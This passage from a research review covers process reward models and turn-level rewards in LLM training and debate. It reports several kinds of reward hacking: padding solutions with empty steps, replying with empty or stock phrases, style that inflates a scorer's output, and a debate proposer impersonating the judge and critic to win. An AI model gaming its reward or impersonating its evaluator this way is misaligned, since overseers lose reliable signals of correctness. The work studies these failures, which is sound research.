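The weighted average penalises that shortcut. In the train solution, which has a wrong answer, suppose the PRM flags only the last step, with probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. With α = 1, the prediction for the whole solution is only 0.48. If the PRM flags every step from step 2 onwards, with probabilities of 0, 1, 1 and 1, the prediction rises to 0.89. Flagging from step 1 would give 1, but correct solutions often begin with the same step, and training would penalise flagging it in those solutions. Over many solutions, the penalties for flagging too late and too early should move the first flag towards the first real mistake.

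The team compared this method with others on the solutions from *Math-Shepherd*, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for *Math-Shepherd*'s hard labels and 30.8 for OmegaPRM. SCAN scored only 29.1 here, so much of its earlier success probably came from how Ding and colleagues generate and select their data. The team chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gave their method a small advantage on that part.

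The method still trails PRMs that learn from human step labels. One cause is that final answers don't reliably show whether the reasoning was sound. When trained instead on whole-solution labels derived from the human judgements in PRM800K, the method nearly matched a PRM trained on every step label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels had very low F1 scores, and concluded that step-by-step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

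## How do models exploit step-level rewards?

A process reward model (PRM) can be good at picking the best of several solutions and still badly degrade a model trained on its scores. DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for not using PRMs in R1.

Suppose a PRM greatly overrates one odd kind of solution, which the solver writes once in 10,000 attempts. In best-of-8 selection, that solution turns up for fewer than one problem in a thousand, so it hardly affects the results. But a training run that samples 512 solutions per update will meet it about once every 20 updates. Each time, it gets a very high reward and training makes it more likely, so it soon becomes common. The policy therefore shifts towards solutions that the PRM overrates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this as a problem of extrapolation, because as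 the policy changes, the reward model has to score text less and less like its training data.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, compared two PRMs with the same architecture, trained on the same PRM800K solutions. One learned from the human labels, while the other used no labels and learned from the probabilities that a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. They were about equally good at choosing among eight solutions, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. When each PRM was the only reward for training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the one trained on human labels caused a collapse in under 50 updates, while the other lasted the whole run with no sign of hacking. With a more general solver of the same size, both eventually led to hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained the difference,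 but a PRM's accuracy at choosing among solutions doesn't show that it is safe to train on.

### What the sum, the product and the minimum encourage

How a model can exploit step-level rewards depends largely on how the designer combines the step scores. Suppose a solver writes three useful steps and the process reward model (PRM) gives each of them 0.9. A second response adds five empty steps, such as "Let us continue carefully", and each gets 0.95 because it contains nothing wrong. A third response consists of a single empty step.

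| Rule | Three useful steps | The same three plus five empty steps | One empty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 7.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Summing the step scores encourages padding, because every step with a positive score adds to the reward. Multiplying them encourages the solver to write fewer steps or merge several into one, because every imperfect step lowers the reward. Taking the minimum neither rewards nor penalizes padding, but it encourages the solver to avoid any claim that the PRM might score low. Under every rule except the sum, the solver gets a higher reward for writing nothing than for solving the problem.

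### Padding with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for the right final answer plus a PRM's score for every step. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%, and adding an ORM's score made no difference. Adding the PRM's step scores instead lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

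The model filled its solutions with short steps. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which all scored above 0.95, and later produced steps of a single word or an emoji. Even a step about "nothing" scored 0.13. The response's total reward was 146.42, while a right answer was worth only 5.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

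rₖ = min(PRMₖ − η, 0).

With η = 0.95, each useful step in the table gets −0.05 and each empty step gets 0, so padding no longer pays. Their other remedy, Delta, gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one:

rₖ = PRMₖ − PRMₖ₊₁.

The method ignores the PRM's score for the last step, where the answer reward applies instead. The differences between consecutive scores add up to the first score, so the short and the padded response both get 0.9. This resembles potential-based shaping, an older technique that also rewards changes in a score.

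Using both remedies gave 31.4% accuracy, less than one point above the answer reward alone. The combination also helped nearly all the other models tested, but its main effect was to stop the PRM from doing harm. Simpler fixes did not prevent the harm. With a fixed penalty per step, or with the reward divided by the solution's length, some repetitive solutions still scored higher than a correct one. Standardising the PRM's scores only delayed the fall in accuracy, which was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

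### Why the minimum helps, and how it fails

*Stop Summation* blames the sum for most of the hacking. Its method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. If w is the step with the lowest score, the return for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

PURE penalizes the lowest-scoring step and the steps that led up to it, and gives later steps no reward or penalty. In practice, it uses a smooth approximation of this rule that gives low scores more weight.

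In one training run, a solver that had to rotate a complex number wrote three steps of preparation and then six steps of working, some of them wrong. When each step's return was the sum of its own score and all later scores, the preparation steps got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every working step got a negative return. Training on those returns teaches a solver to write preparation without starting the working. Under PURE, all nine steps got a negative return, and the first wrong step got the lowest.

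With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the sum version collapsed after 25 updates. The minimum version averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks using only PRM scores, compared with 48.3% for training only on answer checks. A mixture of PRM scores and answer checks for one problem in ten averaged 53.3%. Most of that gain comes from AMC 2023, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60.0% each. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages are within about a point of each other. The mixture also came first with two other base models, by two to three points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the four-point gain suggests.

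Even with the minimum step score, training on PRM scores alone broke down after 270 updates. The PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the solver had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't reflect whether a solution follows. *Stop Summation* also describes a version whose baseline penalised solutions with more steps, which led the solver to write each solution as a single, very long step.

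In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small solver on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They scored each solution by its lowest step score. One of the PRMs they used came from Zhang and colleagues and is very good at finding first errors. With this PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy dropped to zero. The solver answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is almost exactly the empty response from the table, and it scores well because it contains no mistake.

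Training on PRM scores can also shorten solutions without removing all the reasoning. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that adding the average step score to the answer reward led to shorter responses and lower accuracy than using the answer reward alone. The paper attributes this to the PRM's training labels. Steps after a first error rarely lead to a right answer, so the PRM had learned to give low scores to late steps in general.

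### Writing in the style that the PRM prefers

The other PRM that Tiwari and colleagues tested estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The solver's reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy never got above 4%. The low accuracy is expected because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, but the rise in reward is surprising.

To find out why, they had a language model reword the trained solver's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but rewording brought it down to 0.472. So style accounted for

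(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

of the gain. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but that doesn't make it better mathematics, since the answers were still almost all wrong.

Testing the PRM on ordinary solutions wouldn't have revealed this weakness, because rewording such solutions changed the scores of a larger PRM from the same family by only 0.02 on average. Training had produced the particular phrases that the PRM was sensitive to.

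A second PRM can help detect this kind of hacking. *VeriGate* reports that a solver trained on one PRM's scores for hard problems averaged 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from another. The solver's high-scoring wrong solutions were longer than its low-scoring wrong ones and used certain stock words unusually often.

### A model that scores every turn

The closest experiment to scoring debate turns comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent with 9 billion parameters to edit film trailers, using tools to inspect and cut the footage. One language model scored each turn three times, and a different one helped score the finished edit. The advantage for turn t was

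Aₜ = A(outcome) + λ × A(turn),

where A(turn) compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task.

| Reward | Final score | Turns | Tool calls | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.284 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + turn scores, λ fixed at 0.5 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + turn scores, λ reduced to zero | 0.447 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

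At first the turn scores helped, because they encouraged the agent to look at the footage and check its work. But when the weight on those scores stayed fixed, the agent kept doing more of both until it often ran out of turns before delivering an edit. The outcome reward was present throughout and didn't prevent this. Taking more turns didn't in itself raise the agent's total, since each turn was compared only with its counterparts. Inspecting the footage or the work once more probably scored better than finishing, the same problem that led the web-shopping agent to avoid buying.

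Reducing λ to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept most of the benefit. The gain was largest on the longest task, where the score rose from 0.201 with outcome reward alone to 0.293. Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after seeing when training with a fixed λ went wrong, so someone with a new task would have to find the right timing by trial and error.

### Keeping a trusted outcome in charge

A designer can gate PRM scores so that they count only under certain conditions, instead of adding them to every reward. *VeriGate* uses the PRM only when every sampled solution to a problem has failed the answer check, a case in which ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. If some solutions pass and others fail, the answer check alone sets the reward.

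When the gate opens, each step gets the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones in the solution,

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₙ,

and its advantage is (cⱼ − mean) / (standard deviation), calculated over all steps in the group.

In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, training on the product of a PRM's scores gave 14.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% for ordinary GRPO. Adding the gate raised this to 39.6%. The full method scored 41.6% with its gate and 34.0% without it. On AMC problems, the full method scored 27.7% against GRPO's 15.1%, but on MATH-500 an improved version of GRPO with no PRM beat it with 44.4%. The gate prevented large losses in accuracy, but the evidence that the PRM itself adds much is mixed.

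*VeriGate* proves that its advantages don't change if a habit of the solver's shifts or rescales all the values cⱼ for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover padding, which raises some values more than others. Suppose a group contains only the three-step response and the padded one from the earlier table, and both have the wrong answer. The values are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the short response, and 7.45, 6.55, 5.65, 4.75, 3.8, 2.85, 1.9 and 0.95 for the padded one. The mean of all eleven values is about 3.57, so training would discourage every step of the short response and encourage the first five steps of the padded one, two of which are empty.

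So the method relies on the gate staying closed most of the time. Before training, all of the small solver's sampled solutions failed on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of problems in a harder collection. The PRM would therefore set the reward for most hard problems, and *VeriGate* shows that PRM scores match correctness worst on hard problems.

Other methods apply the opposite condition and reward good steps only when the final answer is right. In *H²R* (2026), a wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its process score. *StructReward* (2026) gets the same effect by multiplying the process reward by the answer reward. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* starts from a full reward for a right answer and reduces it if the PRM's score falls sharply from one step to the next. In its experiments, these drops remained a useful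 sign of error during training, even when the scores themselves worked poorly as a reward.

*H²R* tested its strict gate against a softer gate and no gate. Accuracy was 45.65% with the strict gate, 41.30% with the softer one and 39.13% with none. The share of wrong solutions that still had high process scores was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. These shares are probably better evidence than the accuracies, which would fit a test of just 46 questions, where the strict gate would have got only two or three more answers right.

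This kind of gate works only if the solver is sometimes right. *What Broke & Why* warns that if nearly every attempt fails, the gate never opens and the solver learns nothing from the process reward. It recommends starting with worked examples, partial credit or easier tasks.

Both kinds of gate also need a reliable answer checker. In one run in *Stop Summation*, the checker began to accept long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

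### The same exploits in a debate

A debate usually has a fixed number of turns, so a debater can't collect more turn scores by speaking more often, but it can put more statements into each turn. If the scorer rates every statement and adds up the ratings, a critic gains by including safe remarks. In the debate about divisibility by 24, it could point out that 24 is even, that 12 is smaller than 24 and that proofs should justify each inference. These remarks are true but don't help the judge. If the scorer instead rates a turn by its weakest statement, the critic has a reason to leave out the counterexample, which might be wrong, and keep the safe remark about proofs.

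A critic could also split one point into several. For example, "12 is a counterexample" becomes three statements: 4 divides 12, 6 divides 12, and 24 doesn't. If each statement scores 0.9 and the scores are added, the critic earns 2.7 instead of 0.9. Spelling out an argument like this may help a weak judge, so a designer can't simply ban splitting.

Models that write critiques have already exploited their rewards in a similar way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to judge answers, with a reward for making the same criticisms as people. When the reward measured only how many of the human criticisms the model had covered, the model produced far too many criticisms. A measure that also penalised irrelevant criticisms worked for longer, but eventually the model repeated identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward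 fell. The team then told the scorer to check for repetition first, which catches a repeated point more easily than a single point split into several.

Style is harder to control, because a debater is supposed to write persuasively. The same tricks, such as the invented quotations that Kenton and colleagues saw, would probably work on both the judge and a scorer built from the same model, so turn scores and favorable verdicts could increase together and hide the problem. Zhao and colleagues could see their two measures diverge partly because different models produced them. A designer could also have another model reword each turn before it is scored, though careless rewording might damage a precise argument.

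In mathematics, the best defence is to count step rewards only when a trusted check confirms the final answer. Debate can't rely on this defence, because the verdict itself may be wrong. Suppose turn scores count only for the winner. If the critic in the debate about 24 fails to name 12 and the judge wrongly picks the proposer, the proposer's false turns are rewarded and the critic's true ones are not, which makes the judge's mistake more harmful.

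A gate like *VeriGate*'s would open when every sampled version of a turn leads to a losing verdict. That might help if the judge always misses the point about common factors but the turn scorer catches it. However, the reward would then depend on the turn scorer alone, when the verdict provides no check on it.

Designers could still follow *Stop Summation* and mix in some questions with known answers, using those answers instead of the verdict to set the reward. In that experiment, the tenth of problems with checked answers was drawn at random from the full set. But questions that people can't check may differ from any practice questions with known answers, and debaters could learn to argue honestly only on the practice questions.

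## Are step rewards needed in theory, and do they change the best strategy?

Step rewards carry a risk of reward hacking, but they might let a model learn from fewer attempts. Certain kinds provably leave the best strategy unchanged. However, most of the theory concerns a single learner, and some of its conditions fit debate badly.

### Can a learner reconstruct the missing step rewards?

Jia and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. They prove that total rewards are nearly as useful as step rewards, as long as the attempts cover the situations a new policy would encounter and the actions it would take.

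Their method uses half of the attempts to fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals. It then uses this function to fill in the step rewards for the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

Coverage depends on how much more often the new policy takes an action in a given situation than the recorded attempts do. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio:

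C = max d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the probability that an attempt reaches situation s and takes action a there. Take a task of ten steps with two choices at each, where the situation depends only on the step number. If the recorded attempts chose by coin flip, a policy that always picks the first option makes each choice twice as often as the records do, so C = 2. The same ratio for whole attempts is much worse, because only one recorded attempt in 1,024 picks the first option ten times in a row.

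It would be natural to expect the larger ratio to matter when the learner sees only totals. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller one is enough. With D recorded attempts of n steps and M candidate reward functions, one of them correct, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most about

n^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / D),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure.

This is surprising because errors can cancel. A fitted function might overrate the early steps by 0.3, underrate the later ones by 0.3, and still match the total. But if many different openings lead to the same situation, they share the same continuations, so an error that varied between openings would produce wrong totals somewhere in the records.

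Under the theorem, outcome supervision may need more data than process supervision, by a factor that grows with the number of steps, n. For a fixed error, the bound grows with n³, which is 64 for a four-turn debate and 125,000 for an agent that takes 50 actions. The bound is an upper limit, so real tasks may need far less data, but step rewards could still save a lot of data in long tasks.

Debate fits the coverage condition poorly. The situation in a debate is the whole transcript, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that when each action is added to the text so far, the smaller coverage ratio essentially becomes the larger one. In the worst case, a learner with step rewards also needs the same coverage. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer turn scores, but its guarantee for verdicts is weak in debate.

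### When totals hide almost everything

Debate training usually generates new debates as it goes, so it is closer to the setting of *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), where the learner chooses what to try. If some single mixture of situations and actions could cover every policy the learner might use, the paper's algorithm learns from total rewards alone. Its guarantee then requires only about n times as many attempts as a comparable guarantee with step rewards.

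The algorithm has to estimate step rewards and future values together. Chen and colleagues show that the more obvious approach, fitting a reward model first and then exploring according to it, can leave the learner stuck where it learns nothing from new attempts, and in the worst case no number of attempts is enough.

Without good coverage, totals can be far less informative than step rewards. For example, a lock might have 20 switches. The first stage gives one point for each switch in the right position, and the second stage subtracts those points unless all 20 are right. A learner who sees both rewards can find the combination in about 20 tries by flipping one switch at a time. If the learner sees only the total, it is zero for all but one of the 1,048,576 settings, so finding the combination takes about 524,000 tries on average.

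Chen and colleagues prove that such a gap exists in two-step tasks whose rewards depend on d unknown numbers. With step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best policy. With only the total reward, the number needed grows exponentially with d, even though the learner knows exactly how actions change the situation.

A debate can resemble the lock if the judge changes their vote only after a complete refutation. If that refutation requires three points, a critic who has found two gets the same verdict as one who has found none.

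However, the step rewards in both papers are parts of the true total. If the true reward is the verdict, every turn before the last has a true reward of zero, and giving the learner those zeros adds no information. A useful turn score must use other information, such as a person's opinion that a claim is false or the results of extra rollouts. Neither paper measures how useful such information is.

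### Which bonuses leave the best strategy alone?

Extra rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. Going forward now gains 2 points and going back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point each time it goes forward and back, without ever reaching the goal. In a real experiment from 1998, a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus learned to ride in circles.

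The remedy is to take the bonus back when the bicycle retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each situation, and pay the learner for the change:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bicycle gains 3 points for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so a round trip costs 2 points overall.

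The proof takes one line. Over an attempt with n steps, the total reward including the bonuses is

Σ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗrₜ + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner can't affect its starting situation, so this term shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

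Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

### Two or more learners

In a debate, the best strategy depends on the opponent. The usual counterpart of a best policy is then a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to this case. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the bonuses change a player's total by the same amount whichever strategy that player uses, so they don't affect which strategy is best. The equilibria are the same with and without the bonuses, however many players receive them.

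Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove the converse for several players. They also state that the potential must be zero at the end of the game, a condition that matters a great deal for debate.

Bonuses that preserve a game's equilibria can still change which one learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a game in which one player can choose a safe reward of 9 or a gamble. In the gamble, both players get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without bonuses, the players learned to match in 72% of runs. A well-chosen potential raised this to 100%, while a badly chosen one lowered it to zero and the players settled on the safe reward. A bonus that didn't come from a potential led them to mismatch and lose 10, which isn't an equilibrium of the original game.

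Debate is zero-sum, so all its equilibria give a player the same expected reward. Potential-based turn scores therefore can't lead debaters to an equilibrium that gives one of them a lower expected reward. They could still affect which equilibrium the debaters learn, and equilibria might differ in how much the judge learns from the arguments.

### Paying for progress

A policy's chance of success can serve as a potential. In a written solution, a step's advantage under some policy μ is the change it makes to μ's chance of success, so the advantages add up to the final reward minus μ's chance of success at the start. Jia and colleagues prove more generally that, for any policy μ, even a bad one, maximising the total advantage under μ also maximises the original reward.

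They also prove that rewarding the success rate itself, instead of the change in it, can produce the wrong policy. In the invented example below, a solver can either take a gamble that works 60% of the time or use a sound method that always works but that μ usually gets wrong. Before the first step, μ's chance of success is 0.4.

| Approach | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
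|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Sound method | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.6 |

A solver that maximises the sum of success rates takes the gamble, because the sum counts the same 0.6 chance of success three times. Summing the changes in success rate counts each improvement only once. This repeated counting is another reason to distrust summed PRM scores, even when the PRM predicts success perfectly.

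Setlur and colleagues reward each step by how much it changes the success rate of a separate policy, the prover. They argue that using the solver's own success rate instead wouldn't change the direction of the update, because ordinary reinforcement learning already credits each step, on average, with the difference it makes to the solver's chances.

A good prover has to react differently to the solver's good and bad steps. It also can't disagree too strongly with the solver's own chances, or the two parts of the reward will conflict. One way to build a prover is to give the solver K attempts and keep a correct one, which turns a success rate of p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises the solver's rate from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.20. With K = 4, the prover's rate rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step's score is about 0.42, roughly double the solver's gain. With K = 32, the rate rises only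 from 0.97 to nearly 1, and the score is 0.03.

In experiments on MATH, Setlur and colleagues found that solvers with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters ended up over 7% more accurate with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and learned about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both solvers, even though they soon outperformed it. When the researchers instead rewarded the success rate of a strong prover, the solver learned only to rephrase the question.

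This is stronger support for crediting individual steps than the experiments that merged step scores into one number. However, the prover's rollouts also gave the solver information that the outcome-trained version did not have.

The shaping theorem doesn't cover their update rule, which credits each step with its own progress under the prover but leaves out the progress of later steps. If later progress were included, the terms would cancel and the prover would only add a baseline. Leaving it out lets the prover influence exploration but gives up the theorem's guarantee that the best strategy stays the same, so it matters that the prover roughly agrees with the solver.

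### Scoring a debate by changes in belief

If a judge can report how strongly they believe debater A after every turn, that belief can serve as the potential. Suppose it starts at 0.50, then moves to 0.70, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.75.

| Turn | Judge's belief in A | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.50 | | |
| 1. A speaks | 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2. B speaks | 0.40 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
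| 3. A speaks | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 4. B speaks | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total | | +0.25 | −0.25 |

A's total is the final belief minus the first, or 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. A can't affect the first belief, so these scores give A the same incentives as a single reward equal to the final belief.

The guarantee holds only if training credits each turn with later changes as well as its own. A's first turn then gets 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, and its second gets 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. With a single final reward, both turns would get 0.75. Subtracting the belief before each turn as a baseline means A isn't blamed for damage B had already done to its position.

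Crediting a turn only with the immediate change it produces would make debaters short-sighted. In the debate about divisibility by 24, the critic's request for a number would score zero, but counting the later changes too would give it 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70.

Each debater's score also has to include the changes in the judge's belief caused by the other's turns. If A were scored only on its own turns, it would get 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 in the debate above. Suppose A could make its best argument at once, so that the belief went from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 and 0.80. A would finish in a stronger position but score only 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34. A would therefore score higher by holding back an argument, letting B pull the judge away, and then winning the judge back, much as the bicycle gains reward by going back and forth.

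Relative changes cause a similar problem. *AutoPSV* (2024) labels reasoning steps by the relative change in a verifier's confidence, which may be reasonable for finding a first error. But relative changes wouldn't cancel if they were used as debate rewards. A's four changes would be +40%, −43%, +100% and −6%, for a total of +91%, and B's would total +18%, so both debaters would get a positive total reward even though only one can win.

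### How a turn bonus breaks the guarantee

Now suppose the designer adds 0.10 for every turn that contains a quotation. If A argues without quotations, it finishes at 0.75, for a total of 0.25. If A puts a quotation in each of its two turns, it distracts the judge a little and finishes at 0.70, for a total of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The less convincing strategy now earns more, because the bonus is added whether or not the quotations help the judge.

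A transcript only grows, so a debate can't return to an earlier situation. A designer could even describe the quotation bonus as a change in potential, where the potential is the total of all bonuses so far. The bonus can still change the best strategy because this potential isn't zero at the end. In debate, then, whether step rewards can change the best strategy depends only on the condition on the final potential, which means it depends on whether a debater can change the sum of its bonuses.

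Belief changes can also fail this condition if the designer adds them to a verdict instead of replacing the verdict with them. Suppose the judge's belief starts at 0.5, the debater the judge believes more at the end wins, and a win is worth 1. A strategy that always finishes at 0.55 always wins, for a reward of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. Another strategy finishes at 0.95 nine times in ten and at 0.45 otherwise. It wins only 90% of the time, but its average reward is higher, at 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30.

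The designer can restore the guarantee by setting the potential to zero after the last turn, which subtracts the final belief from the total reward. The total is then the verdict minus 0.50 for every strategy.

### A mistaken judge and a noisy score

Rewarding each turn by the change in the judge's belief preserves the bad equilibria along with the good ones. In the version of the debate about 24 where the critic never names 12, the proposer's two false turns earn +0.25 and +0.15, and the critic's true turns earn nothing. If the judge's mistakes make bluffing an equilibrium strategy when the reward is the final belief, it remains one when the reward is the change in belief at each turn.

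The theorem also assumes that the potential of a given situation stays the same. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out this limitation in the earlier proofs, which would matter if the designer retrained the judge along with the debaters. Within one debate, the terms still cancel if the designer records the judge's belief once after each turn and uses it as both the end of that turn and the start of the next, but not if the designer asks the judge twice about the same transcript and gets different answers.

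The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the value of a situation under the best policy, because the immediate reward is then enough to identify the best action. The judge's current belief may be far from that value, as it was after the critic's request for a number.

Noise in the judge's reported beliefs makes small changes hard to detect. If the random error in each report has a standard deviation of 0.10, the error in the difference between two reports has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Noise of that size would usually hide the effect of a turn that truly moves the judge by 0.05. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.025 would take about 32 independent pairs of reports.

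## What happens when debaters are trained on one verdict per debate?

Training on the verdict alone can make a proposer's answers more accurate, but it also teaches critics ways to win without finding mistakes.

### Debates about assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reported its confidence in each answer.

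Training raised the debating model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also won more often, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge picked the right answer 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases whose authors hadn't seen each other's arguments. It was just as accurate after debates with one speech per side as after debates with two. If a judge mostly ignores rebuttals, its verdict contains little information about which ones were good.

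Because the researchers assigned the answers, this experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model choose better answers. Later experiments let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right.

### Adding a critic to a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both proposer and critic in solving problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On held-out problems, the judge by itself answered 66.7% correctly. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

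The table shows the best accuracy of the proposer's solutions on held-out problems. Only the RLVR version used the answer key for training.

| Training | What decides the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| AB | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Program checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key. A third protocol, ABA, adds a rebuttal by the proposer, but it did no better than AB with this judge in early tests.

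The two-point gain comes from three runs of A and four of AB, which differed in their prompts or maximum critique length. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that AB has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. As training continued, accuracy fell without a critic but levelled off near its highest value with one. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

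Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It equals 1 if the judge's decisions always match the answer key, and is about 0 if they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It makes the correct decision 75% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.19 because it accepts nearly everything.

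Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily while its rewards kept rising. The proposer had learned to write the judge's review in advance. By 30% through training, about 90% of solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 is finished by lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 2⁷ = 128. Its solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it. The answer is wrong because the secretary may type some older letters before letter 9 arrives, or may have typed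 letter 9 before lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left after lunch, letter 9 has k + 2 possibilities, and the correct total is 704.

When the proposer faced a critic, it stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about ambiguous wording, which rarely won a majority of votes. In one debate, the proposer's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots. The critic pointed out in under 100 words that the equation had only one real root, and the judge correctly ruled against the proposer.

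The rewards overrode the instructions. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later, because the critic loses votes when it agrees with the proposer. In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Training on verdicts still brought its accuracy back to roughly the usual peak.

### Word limits, rebuttals and numbered steps

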